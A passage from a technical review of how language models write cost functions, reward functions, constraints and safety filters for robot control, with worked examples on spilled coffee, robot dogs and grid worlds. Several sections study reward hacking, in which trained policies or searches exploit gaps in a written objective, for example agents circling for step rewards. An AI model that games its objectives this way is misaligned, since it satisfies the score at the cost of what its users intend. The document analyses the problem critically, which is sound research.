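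Even the reference answers in this study include a constraint that doesn't match the written requirement. The requirement limits the *total* change in velocity over the first half of the trajectory to 2 millimetres per second, but the example code applies that limit to each time step separately. The first half has about 100 steps, so the code would permit a total change of up to about 200 millimetres per second.

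### Compulsory terms and ratings out of ten

*Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write only the cost function for a robot that drives among people. The constraints that prevent collisions are fixed, so no instruction can remove them. The model must always include cost terms for acceleration, turning and speed, so it can't leave out smoothness. But it must also choose how heavily to weight smoothness, whether or not the user has mentioned it.

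Because language models are unreliable at choosing weights, the researchers had the model rate the importance of each term from 0 to 10. The software divides each rating by the average rating to get the weight. This keeps the weights in a sensible range, but each rating matters only relative to the others. The model misapplied the instruction "Be smoother" in two of ten attempts. It correctly raised the ratings for acceleration and turning, but it raised the ratings for staying on the path by more, so the smoothness weights did not go up.

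The fixed constraints worked, with no collisions in 60 simulated runs down a corridor. What happened short of a collision depended on the cost:

| Addition to "Follow the reference path" | Average speed | Closest distance to a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 m/s | 0.22 m |
| "Drive quickly" | 2.56 m/s | 0.19 m |
| "Drive carefully" | 1.38 m/s | 0.15 m |
| Keep at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 1.74 m/s | 1.16 m |

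When told to drive carefully, the robot slowed down by almost half but passed closer to people than under any other instruction. This is probably because the standard cost for following a path has terms for the path, speed, acceleration and turning, but none for distance to people. With such a cost, the model can represent care only as slow, smooth driving, which is not what many pedestrians would mean by it.

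The measured distance of 1.16 metres also seems to fall short of the 1.5 metres requested. One reason may be that the distance was a cost term, which the optimiser can trade against progress. Another may be that the two distances were measured differently. The reported distance must be from edge to edge, since the robot came within 15 centimetres of a person without a collision, while the generated costs use the distance between centres. Measured between centres, the robot may well have kept 1.5 metres away. An instruction can therefore give an exact distance and still leave open how to measure it.

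*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) later applied the same approach to cars. The language model must provide all the weights every time, including the unchanged ones. The user then reads a plain description of the new behaviour, without numbers, and must approve it before the car changes anything. This should catch cases where the model has misunderstood an instruction such as "I am feeling dizzy".

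A passenger who approves a plain-language description of new cost weights may miss a side effect of the change. The car's cost function has a very large fixed penalty for trajectories with a collision probability above 5%, and an adjustable penalty for smaller risks. Suppose all the adjustable weights start at 5, and the language model doubles the three that discourage hard braking and sharp steering. The weight for collision risk stays at 5, but small risks now count half as much relative to comfort. The description "the car will brake and steer more gently" would be accurate, but it omits that the car will now accept slightly more risk for a smoother ride.

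Hard limits can be adjustable too. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025), the model may change only a named list of settings, whose defaults appear in its prompt. The list includes the maximum sideways acceleration, with guidance to set it high for aggressive driving. This limit can keep a coffee from spilling only if the model has information about the coffee when it sets the value.

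### Free-form costs, fixed libraries and demonstrations

Researchers have since tried giving the language model more freedom. In *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026), the model writes the whole cost function as code, for tasks such as flipping a box against a wall, and rewrites it if the robot keeps failing. The prompt requires numeric weights and includes the instruction "choose reasonable magnitudes". The model sometimes chose weights in a ratio of 1000 to 1, so the term with the smaller weight had practically no effect on the motion. Cicek and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model justify the relative importance of each term and keep the weights roughly between 0.1 and 10.

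They also published one complete cost function, for pushing a cutting board until its handle sticks out over the edge of a table and then picking it up. If the real values are missing, a section labelled "safe defaults" sets the target overhang to 6 cm and the distance from the board's starting centre to the table edge to 25 cm. With that default distance, the robot could start to pick up the board on a larger table while the handle was still over the tabletop. If there is no contact reading, the code assumes the gripper is touching the board, which sets the penalty for losing contact to zero.

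Cicek and colleagues report a related error in the condition for switching from pushing to picking up. The model sometimes checked whether an edge of the board was past the edge of the table, instead of whether the handle stuck out far enough and the board had stopped sliding. Missing or ambiguous switching conditions occurred in fewer than 10% of trials, but did more damage than slightly wrong weights.

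*Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) returns to a fixed library. GPT-5.6-sol builds each stage of a task from twelve kinds of cost term, sets their weights and targets, and decides when the stage is complete. The system tries the result in a simulated copy of the scene, and the model revises it if the attempt fails. On four table-top tasks, 26 of 40 first attempts succeeded, and the total rose to 36 after at most two revisions. Without the library, 14 first attempts succeeded.

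Lu and colleagues also ran Language to Rewards, a 2023 system, with the same new language model, and it succeeded in 11 of 40 trials. Language to Rewards cannot automatically revise a failed attempt, so it is fairer to compare this result with the 26 first attempts that succeeded under the new system. The result still suggests that a much stronger language model doesn't make up for a cost function that lacks the right terms.

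In one trial, the task ended with releasing the eraser, but the model kept a term for holding it in the final stage, so the eraser stayed in the gripper. The term had helped guide the earlier stages but contradicted the instruction in the last one. The model removed the term in response to the simulation result.

The part of this system that helps most with missing constraints is a cost that engineers, not the language model, add to every stage. It penalises jerky commands, fast joint movement, large contact forces, and movement of any object that the model hasn't listed as meant to move. In the mug example, this would discourage the robot from pushing the laptop aside, even if neither the user nor the model had thought of the laptop. It wouldn't stop coffee from dripping onto the keyboard, because the simulator treats every object as rigid and so doesn't model the coffee. And because it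 is a cost and not a constraint, a strong enough incentive to hurry could still outweigh it.

*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds on NARRATE but learns its costs and constraints from demonstrations instead of having the language model write the costs. It uses 20 demonstrations for each of 90 small movements. It infers constraints from detours. If the demonstrator didn't take an existing lower-cost path, something along that path was probably off limits. This can reveal a condition that the demonstrator would never have thought to state. The system did about as well as NARRATE at stacking cubes and building shapes, and better at wiping a pan (94% against 62%).

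The system can also reject a step before acting if it differs too much from the descriptions of the demonstrated movements. After demonstrations of 4 to 12 cm, it opened a drawer by 5.8 cm when instructed to open it by 5 cm and by 8.9 cm when instructed to open it by 10 cm, and it rejected an instruction to open it by 15 cm. Few of the other systems can reject a step. But the check only measures whether a step is unfamiliar, so it doesn't detect ambiguity in the user's instruction. By the time it runs, the language model has already divided the instruction into steps and replaced "the mug" with a phrase like "object two", which resembles the descriptions of the demonstrations.

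## Reward functions for trained policies

A robot under model predictive control evaluates its cost function at every step, so an engineer who changes a weight sees the effect immediately. When a policy is trained instead, a reward function scores a simulated robot's attempts at the task, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a neural network so that the robot's movements earn higher scores. The finished network then controls the real robot without the reward function, so if the reward left out a condition, adding it means training again.

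### How Eureka searches for a reward

Experts who write these rewards by hand usually need many rounds of trial and error. Eureka, a 2023 system by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues, gave the work to GPT-4. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, summarise its loop:

1. The language model receives a task description in words and a summary of the simulator's code, which shows the quantities a reward can use.
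2. The model writes several candidate reward functions.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy in simulation with each candidate.
4. A *fitness function*, F, scores each trained policy on the task.
5. The model receives the best candidate, its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes new candidates.

After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the reward whose policy scored highest:

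*r*\* = argmax F(π*ᵣ*)

where π*ᵣ* is the policy trained with reward *r*. The loop therefore contains two formal objectives. The language model writes *r*, which trains the policy, but a person writes F, which decides which *r* wins. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, call this a serious limitation, because Eureka can refine a reward but can't define what good performance is.

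The score F tends to be much simpler than what the user wants. For a robot dog that should run at 2 metres per second, Ma and colleagues compute F by summing exp(−(*v* − 2)²/0.25) over the steps of a run, where *v* is the forward speed. A step at 2 m/s earns 1 point and a step at 1.5 m/s earns 0.37, no matter how much the dog strains its motors. In simulation, a policy can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search comes to favour reward functions without safety terms, as Ma and colleagues explain.

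A search that selects for speed can choose a reward without a penalty for motor strain even if the language model usually includes one. Suppose nine out of ten candidates include the penalty, and it always reduces speed slightly. Cardenoso and Caarls ran Eureka with five rounds of eight candidates, 40 in total. If these were independent and otherwise equally good, the chance that at least one lacked the penalty would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%, and the search would select one that did. This figure is only an illustration, because real candidates differ in many other ways and later ones build on earlier ones.

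The feedback can have the same effect. In the DrEureka version of the loop, the prompt includes advice that if part of a reward hardly changes during training, the algorithm can't optimise it as written. One suggested remedy is to discard that part. A penalty for bumping into people would never change in a simulation that contains no people, so the model could discard it on this advice.

### Doing without the human-written score

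Cardenoso and Caarls tried to remove the dependence on F. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives only a written description of the robot and the objective. A language model proposes a way to measure performance, then writes code to calculate it and rank the candidates. The system builds three such evaluators and takes a majority vote.

The study compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five simulated tasks, running each system ten times per task with GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model. LEARN-Opt's best reward function was comparable to or better than Eureka's best. The average reward function from either system did worse than the simulator's original on every task, so a user would need several runs and a way to pick the best result. The study reintroduced human-written measures at this last step to pick the best reward functions.

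Those measures also depend on choices that the instructions don't specify. "Open the cabinet door" becomes a count of the steps during which a *drawer* is open by at least 0.35 (presumably metres). A language model that writes its own measure works from the same short instruction. Voting helps when the three evaluators make different mistakes, but if all three ignore motor strain because the objective doesn't mention it, they can all vote for a reward that damages the motors.

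More recent work has mostly kept the human score and improved the search. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model to propose unusual rewards, cautiously repair the best one, and combine good ones. It also keeps the five best rewards so far, whereas Eureka builds only on the latest round. On six tasks, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46, on a scale where the simulator's hand-written reward scores 1. R2E is clearly better at maximising a given measure, but it does not protect against gaps in that measure, which a stronger search is more likely to exploit.

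The timing of reward comparisons also matters. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) copies a partly trained policy, trains each copy briefly with a different reward, and checks which copy improves most. The rankings were unreliable while the policy was still weak. On a cabinet-opening task, training first with an easy reward and then with one closer to the real task gave an average peak success of 0.39, compared with 0.22 for using the second reward throughout, though results varied a lot between runs. This suggests that an early comparison could reject a penalty that supplies a missing constraint. A penalty for spilling coffee, for example, has no measurable benefit until the policy can lift the mug.

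### Stating the safety requirements in words

DrEureka was an attempt to make Eureka's rewards work outside simulation. Ma and colleagues added safety requirements to the task description and tested the policies on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, along a five-metre track with a target speed of 2 m/s.

| Reward | Domain randomisation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, without safety text | No | 0.00 ± 0.00 m/s |
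| DrEureka, with safety text | No | 1.21 ± 0.39 m/s |
| DrEureka, with safety text | Yes, average of 16 settings | 1.66 ± 0.25 m/s |
| Written by engineers | Yes | 1.32 ± 0.44 m/s |

*Domain randomisation* means varying the simulator's physics, such as friction and mass, during training so that the policy can cope with a real world that differs from the simulation. It addresses errors in the simulator, not omissions from the task description. Comparing 0.00 with 1.21 m/s therefore shows what the safety text contributed, because neither policy had domain randomisation. The difference between 0.00 and 1.66 m/s also includes the improvement from domain randomisation.

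Even in the fair comparison, the prompts differ by more than one unstated constraint. The prompt without safety text specifies only running forward at exactly 2 m/s. The longer one adds that the policy will run on a real robot, and that the robot should move steadily and smoothly, hold its torso at a height of 0.34 metres, keep its body level, and avoid the joint limits. Some of these requirements describe good running as much as safety. The language model also wrote the two rewards in separate searches, and each condition seems to rest on one final reward, so luck may account for part of the difference.

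The winning reward multiplies five factors:

*R* = e^(−|*v* − 2|) · e^(−5|*h* − 0.34|) · e^(−5*o*) · *d* · e^(−0.1Δ)

Here *h* is the torso's height, *o* measures how far the body is from level, and Δ is the change in the motor commands since the last step. The factor *d* is 0 if any joint exceeds its limits and 1 otherwise.

Every factor corresponds to something in the prompt. None penalises motor torque, although Ma and colleagues use a torque penalty as their example of a safety term that the search tends to lose. DrEureka is therefore good evidence that a language model can turn stated requirements into a working reward, but not that it adds requirements nobody has stated.

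The model generated the numbers in the exponents, and the prompt doesn't specify how to trade height against speed. With a 5 in the height factor, a torso 20 cm too low reduces the reward as much as running 1 m/s too slowly, since either one multiplies it by e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

In a second task, turning a cube in a robot hand, a requirement changed when it was translated into a reward. The prompt asks for as many turns as possible, but also gives a preferred speed of about 0.25 radians per second "for safety" and says that faster is okay. Ma and colleagues note that the policy earns nothing explicitly for exceeding that speed, but in the printed code it does. The rotation term is worth 0.25 points at 0.25 radians per second and 0.88 points at 1.25. The best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, or 0.47 radians per second, nearly twice the preferred speed. This counted as a success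 because the experiment measured total rotation. The conflict was already in the prompt, and the reward function favoured speed with no indication that it did so.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

Some tasks reward a policy so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from. In DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it earns a reward only at the end. An agent that acts at random may never reach the goal. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, which is called *reward shaping*. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write the shaping rewards and studied what went wrong.

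One of the most damaging faults was *reward flooding*, in which small, frequent rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. One generated function gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal in about 5% of attempts. The training algorithm discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so walking forward forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 points. If the goal is worth 1 point, reaching it earns less than this and also stops the step rewards.

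One form of reward shaping avoids this. It assigns each state *s* a value Φ(*s*) and sets the bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* to γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount factor. Over a walk of *T* steps that starts and ends at *s*, the discounted bonuses add up to (γᵀ − 1)Φ(*s*). This total is zero or negative whenever Φ isn't negative, so walking in circles earns nothing. Bonuses in this form leave the best policy unchanged, but the system doesn't require the language model to use them.

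The other common fault was misreading the interface, such as assigning the wrong meaning to an action number or using a data field that the documentation didn't list. When Wang and colleagues described every action and field in the prompt, all the first and final versions passed automatic checks for such errors.

The study mainly proposed treating reward writing as debugging. After a short training run, the system diagnoses the fault and the model revises the reward code. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate on DoorKey-8×8 rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% after refinement, but the controls make it less clear what caused the improvement.

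| Reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Basic prompt, one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Refined using performance figures only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Refined using figures and a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Refined using figures, the list and a specific diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Full documentation and list of faults, one attempt | 79.2% | 52.1% |
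| The same first attempt, then refined | 94.6% | 46.5% |
| Two candidates, the better one revised twice without diagnosis | 98.4% | 61.7% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model about common faults, whether or not the system has diagnosed one. When the model was given the same information for its first attempt, refinement raised the average on one task and lowered it on the other. Wang and colleagues repeated that comparison with Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and none of the six differences across three models and two tasks was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Opus 5 averaged 91.1% and 84.2% on its first attempts and 99.9% on both tasks after refinement, so newer models already avoid many of these faults.

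The variation between rewards is more relevant to a robot's user. On DoorKey-8×8, training ten times with one generated reward gave success rates with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Training once with each of ten rewards written from the same prompt, using the same random seed, gave a standard deviation of 47.5 points. A fuller test combined five rewards with five training seeds, and the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variance, with an uncertainty interval from 66% to 100%. The same prompt could therefore produce a policy that solves the task or one that rarely does, depending on which reward the model wrote.

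The pattern was weaker elsewhere. The choice of reward accounted for about 50% of the variance on KeyCorridor (interval 0% to 90%) and about 7% with a simulated hopping robot.

The diagnosis also needs a correct definition of success. It warns of "reward hacking" when the average reward exceeds 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. Running and hopping tasks have no success criterion, so the software recorded zero success and issued the warning in every round. In response, the model removed useful parts of the reward. When a task has a success criterion, the diagnosis can detect an agent that collects points without reaching the goal, but it would miss one that reaches the goal and breaks something on the way.

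### When the model designs the whole problem

Besides a reward, reinforcement learning requires someone to choose what the policy observes, which actions it can take and when an attempt ends. Together these make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard formal description of a sequential decision problem. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can write a complete MDP from a task description.

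Their system, ARPG, uses several GPT-5.2 agents that work through the objective, variables, constraints and reward in that order. They compared it with two general coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.2. The table shows how many of ten runs generated an environment that ran without errors and how many produced a policy that performed the task.

| Task | Claude Code: ran / learned | Codex: ran / learned | ARPG: ran / learned |
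|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" runs forward | 9 / 0 | 8 / 4 | 9 / 9 |
| Humanoid walks forward | 9 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 7 / 4 |
| Arm reaches a position | 10 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 9 / 9 |
| Arm lifts an object | 9 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 9 / 4 |

Error messages helped the coding agents get their programs running, but a program can run without errors and still describe a task that no policy can learn. Je-Gal and colleagues inspected some of the failures and found parts that were inconsistent with each other.

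In several ant designs, the observed speed was relative to the robot's body, while the reward was for progress in a fixed direction in the world. The two match only while the robot faces that direction. If it has turned by an angle ψ and runs straight ahead at speed *v*, its progress in the fixed direction is *v* cos ψ. At 60 degrees, that is half its speed, and at 180 degrees the robot is moving in the opposite direction. Code that uses the body's speed as progress gives the full reward at every angle. "Run forward" can mean either quantity, and the simulator accepts either because both are in metres per second.

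Conditions for ending an attempt also caused problems. One humanoid design ended the attempt whenever any part except a foot touched something with a force above 10 newtons, roughly the weight of one kilogram. A robot that put out a hand to steady itself would fail at once and have little chance to learn to recover. Some designs for lifting an object ended the attempt when the object's height fell below −0.05, 0.25 or 0.32 metres, without specifying where height zero was. If zero is the tabletop, a small object resting on the table is already below 0.25. If zero is the floor, an object lying on the floor is still above −0.05, so dropping it there would not end the attempt.

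A reward function that Claude Code wrote for a humanoid robot shows how reasonable terms can combine to create the wrong incentive. It gave up to 3.5 points per step for forward speed, scaled by how upright the robot was and how well it faced the right way. Separate bonuses for posture, direction and height were worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 points. A robot that stood still therefore collected 2.3 points per step, about 40% of the maximum, while falling subtracted 8 points.

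Je-Gal and colleagues blame the multiplication because it weakens the reward for a robot's first clumsy steps, but it can't be the whole explanation, since DrEureka's successful reward also multiplies all its factors. In DrEureka's formula, standing still earns only 14% of the maximum. The failed reward's bonuses for standing may therefore have done more harm than the multiplication, but Je-Gal and colleagues examined examples of failure and didn't change one part at a time to find the cause.

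Less detailed instructions did not always lead to worse designs. When Je-Gal and colleagues removed explicit objectives and constraints from the humanoid description, Codex produced an acceptable MDP in seven of ten runs, up from one of ten with the detailed text. ARPG succeeded in eight runs (using GPT-5.0 for this test), Gemini 3 in three, and Claude Code and plain GPT-5.2 in none. They suggest that a short description lets a strong model rely on prior knowledge of walking, while a long one adds requirements that the model may fail to combine.

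This result comes from one task, and a single researcher judged most of the designs against a checklist of things any walking robot needs, such as sensing its joints and detecting a fall. It fits the earlier evidence that models can supply conditions nearly everyone shares. It doesn't show whether they can supply a particular user's unstated preference, such as wanting the humanoid to walk quietly.

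In ARPG, each agent rates its confidence, and a low rating triggers a check by another agent. In 50 humanoid runs, 60 of 350 stages triggered a check. The checks raised the number of satisfied checklist items from 216 to 316 out of 420, fixing 130 faults and introducing 30 new ones. Nobody labelled the other 290 stages, so it is unknown how often agents were confident but wrong.

With the short description, most checks concerned the objective and the variables needed to measure progress. A user could often answer a question about the objective in a few words, but in these tests the system answered it with another language model call. An expert could inspect the answer in the system's records.

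### What training does with an omission

Suppose an engineer trains a robot to bring a mug quickly, using a reward that depends only on delivery time, with no penalty for spilling. If careful carrying is as fast as rough carrying, whether the policy spills may depend on chance. But if careful carrying takes a tenth of a second longer, it earns slightly less reward, so training makes rough movements, and therefore spills, more likely.

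A planner can exploit the same gap, as it did with the `rush` action in the PDDL example, but only by choosing actions in its domain file. Training explores a far larger range of behaviour. In Cardenoso and Caarls's experiments, each policy learned in 4,096 simulated environments at once. With that many attempts, a policy is likely to find even a small or awkward advantage, including one that no engineer thought to forbid. Eureka's outer search adds a second layer of selection by keeping whichever reward produced the highest-scoring policy.

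A trained policy is also harder to inspect than an MPC cost function. An engineer can read the cost function and see that it has no term for coffee, but no single weight in the policy's network stands for "don't spill". If the reward code still exists, reading it can reveal the omission, but not how the omission affects the policy's behavior. To learn that, someone has to watch the robot in a situation where the missing condition matters. Eureka's robot dog was easy to diagnose because it didn't move, but a policy that walks well and spills only when it turns could pass every test done with an empty mug.

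One way to repair a reward is to let people compare behaviours. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 writes a reward *r*₀, which the system then freezes. A second network learns a correction *r′* from choices between pairs of short clips, and the policy trains on the sum, *r*₀ + *r′*. Of the three kinds of starting reward, GPT-5's gave the fastest learning on simulated arm tasks. On walking tasks, learning was slower with GPT-5's reward than with a single term for keeping the torso upright.

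In the main experiments, a script with access to the true reward chose between the clips. People would have to notice the problem themselves, and a comparison can teach the system about spilling only if one clip shows a spill and the other doesn't. Cao and colleagues also put the original reward, *r*₀, on a standard scale and then limit the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step, so a large error in *r*₀ could outweigh the correction. *Inverse reward design*, an older approach, treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Both methods must be applied before training ends. Once the robot is in the kitchen, adding a newly discovered condition requires either more training or a separate component that can block the policy's commands.

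## Controllers, safety filters and end-to-end policies

A component that can block commands works at the bottom of the path, next to the controller. It compares the requested motion and some sensor readings with limits that engineers usually set long before the user spoke.

### What the lowest layers add

Every robot needs such limits, and each one is an unstated default that can change a task's outcome. The table applies five of them, with illustrative values, to the instruction "Bring me the mug from the desk, quickly."

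| Setting | Value | Possible effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.3 m/s | "Quickly" makes no difference above this speed |
| Grip force limit | 10 newtons | A smooth mug slips when full but not when empty |
| Position tolerance | 5 cm | The robot lets go just short of the user's hand |
| Time-out | 30 seconds | The robot gives up, or starts the next step without the mug |
| No feasible motion | Stop and hold still | The mug stays where it is, perhaps above the laptop |

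In *Context-Aware LLM-Based Safe Control Against Latent Risks*, Luu, Ho and colleagues (2024) give each step of a task a time window and a finishing condition. If time runs out before the condition is met, a language model revises the costs and constraints of the later steps, and the robot moves on to those. The user then gets what they asked for only if the revision makes up for the missed step.

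The last row of the table matters most with model predictive control, because the optimiser plans only a short way ahead. Suppose a robot carries a full mug of coffee at 1 m/s and may not brake harder than 2.45 m/s², the limit from the earlier spill calculation. It needs 20 cm to stop. If it plans 0.15 seconds ahead, an obstacle doesn't affect the plan until the robot is about 15 cm away. By then it can't stop without exceeding the braking limit, so no permitted motion exists. Whether it hits the obstacle or spills the coffee then depends on some default.

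In *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025) avoid this by calculating in advance the states from which the robot can keep obeying its limits indefinitely, and requiring every short plan to end in one of them. They simulated an arm that had to carry coffee quickly past an obstacle while planning only 0.15 seconds ahead. It succeeded from 11 of 15 starting positions with this requirement and from 3 of 15 without it. For an arm with this many joints, the calculation relies on a trained network, so there is no formal guarantee.

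Their design lets a language model write the cost function but not the constraints, so the model can't remove a limit by mistake or add one. The coffee was safer in this test because engineers had thought of it and limited each joint's acceleration.

### A safety filter in numbers

A safety filter takes the command *u*₀ from the layer above and passes on the nearest command that obeys its constraints. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function *h* of the robot's state that somebody has written so that *h* ≥ 0 means "safe". At each moment the filter solves

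minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The positive number *α* sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary. Far from the boundary, *h* is large and the condition permits almost any motion. At *h* = 0 the condition becomes d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0, so *h* can't fall. A robot that starts with *h* ≥ 0 therefore keeps *h* ≥ 0, as long as its sensors are accurate, some permitted command exists and its motors carry out that command.

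Suppose an engineer wants the gripper to stay at least 10 cm from the laptop and writes *h* = *d* − 0.1, where *d* is the distance in metres. If the gripper moves straight towards the laptop at speed *v*, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v*, and the condition becomes *v* ≤ *αh*. The planner outputs a speed of 0.8 m/s throughout.

| Distance *d* | *h* | Speed passed on, *α* = 2 | Speed passed on, *α* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
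| 0.60 m | 0.50 | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.20 | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.10 | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both settings protect the laptop from the gripper, which is all that *h* describes. Once the filter starts to slow the robot, *v* equals *αh*, so the robot brakes at a rate of *αv*. Braking is hardest at the start, at 1.6 m/s² when *α* is 2 and 4.0 m/s² when *α* is 5. Coffee reaches the rim at about 2.45 m/s², so the filter causes a spill when *α* is 5, even though its guarantee holds throughout.

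This calculation does not depend on whether the mug is full. To protect the coffee, someone has to think of further functions, such as 10 minus the tilt in degrees.

### Constraints taken from language and from the scene

Several groups have tried to derive such conditions from language or from the meaning of the objects in view. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, use GPT-4 to translate rules that people state in English into temporal logic. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, ask GPT-4o what could go wrong with the objects in the scene. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, take a finished temporal-logic rule and impose it on a trained policy following someone else's instruction.

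| System | Who supplied the constraints | How the system enforces them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Logic experts, who also checked the translation | A monitor rejects any action that would break a rule | No rule broken on a real robot; 34% of runs safe with the rules only in the prompt |
| Brunke and colleagues | GPT-4o; engineers defined the shapes and speeds | A control barrier filter, 45 times a second | Water near books: in violation 0% of the time, against 65% with a collision-only filter |
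| Wang and colleagues | Engineers | Hard constraints in the optimiser | 11 of 15 successes, against 3 of 15 |
| Yüksel and Aksaray | The researchers, acting as operators | The system removes actions that would make the rule impossible to satisfy | Rule satisfied in all 200 runs of each of six set-ups; success at the user's task fell by 1 to 22.5 points |

In simulated homes, Yang and colleagues' monitor kept 84% of runs safe on one set of tasks and 94% on another when nobody checked GPT-4's translations of the rules, and 100% on both when experts did. The perfect scores mean that the robots obeyed the rules they had. The experts had also written those rules, so a rule they hadn't thought of could not count as broken. When a rule contradicted the task, the monitor stopped the robot, while systems without the monitor broke the rule.

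Brunke and colleagues' system comes closer to identifying unstated conditions. It queries GPT-4o about one object and one relation at a time, such as whether a cup of water may go above a laptop. Software then turns "above the laptop" into a region the gripper must avoid. On a test set of just over 50 constraints, GPT-4o's output included 99% of the reference constraints, but only 60% of the constraints it output were in the reference set. A filter built on this output would miss few constraints but would sometimes block harmless motions.

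Brunke and colleagues made "don't rotate the cup" a penalty instead of a hard constraint, because a hard constraint could leave the robot with no feasible motion. This rule is the one most like keeping coffee in a mug, yet it got the weakest protection. The penalty reduced the typical rotation speed by 75%, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot won't rotate the cup. It also measures rotation from the gripper's orientation at pick-up, whatever that was. They turned "caution" into a number too, and in one demonstration this let the robot approach the boundary only a quarter as fast.

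Yüksel and Aksaray's method changes the policy as little as it can. If a policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.7, "left" 0.2 and "right" 0.1, and going forward would make the rule impossible to satisfy, the system removes "forward" and rescales the others to 0.67 and 0.33. In one test, the user's instruction was "find an alarm clock", and there was one in the bedroom and one in the bathroom. The robot found the bathroom clock when the operator's rule excluded the bedroom, and the bedroom clock when the rule excluded the bathroom. Either clock satisfies the instruction, but a user who had the bedroom clock in mind would have no way of knowing that the robot found the other one because of a rule about rooms.

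More recently, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single safety filter network that takes the constraint as text, so engineers don't have to build a new filter for each one. It reduced violations and transferred partly to constraints it hadn't seen in training. However, an expert no longer has a formula to check.

### Policies with no written objective

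Vision-language-action models go further and do without a formula for the task itself. They learn from recorded demonstrations, each of which pairs an instruction ℓ and observations *o* (camera images and joint positions) with the movements *a* that came next. Training adjusts the policy π to

maximise the average of log π(*a* | *o*, ℓ)

Imitation learning rewards the network for giving high probability to what the demonstrators did. If they always did a task a certain way, the network learns that way as a default, whether or not it was in the instruction. For example, if they carried only empty mugs, the robot learns to carry every mug as if it were empty.

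*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. The model produces 50 steps of movement at a time, and a simple controller turns them into motor commands. A few of its defaults are explicit because the training data are labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot runs, the developers always request the top quality score and no mistakes. They set the target duration at the 15th percentile for the task, which is shorter than about 85% of the recorded attempts. The user therefore gets a fast attempt without asking for one, which is sensible for folding laundry but more doubtful for carrying a full mug.

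The model can also work from a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. In principle, a person could see from the picture which mug the robot was about to pick up, though not how fast it would move.

Everything else is in the network's weights, which nobody can read as they would a program or a cost function. The main option is to change the instruction and watch what the robot does.

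### What happens when the words change

Researchers have done this many times since 2025, mostly on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with models trained on those tasks. The first results suggested that the instruction hardly affected what the robot did. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot made nearly the same movement. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the empty space where the bottle had been.

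In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect both by removing the instruction and by giving new, feasible instructions in familiar scenes.

| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
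| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The errors in the last column are unusually pure specification errors, because the robot competently carries out a task that nobody requested. This probably happens because the objects in most LIBERO scenes reveal the task, so a network can do well in training without using the instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, a group of tasks where the scene stays the same and mainly the instruction changes, success without an instruction was only 3.4% to 10.2%. Repetitive training data may make the problem worse. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in such datasets are linguistically unique.

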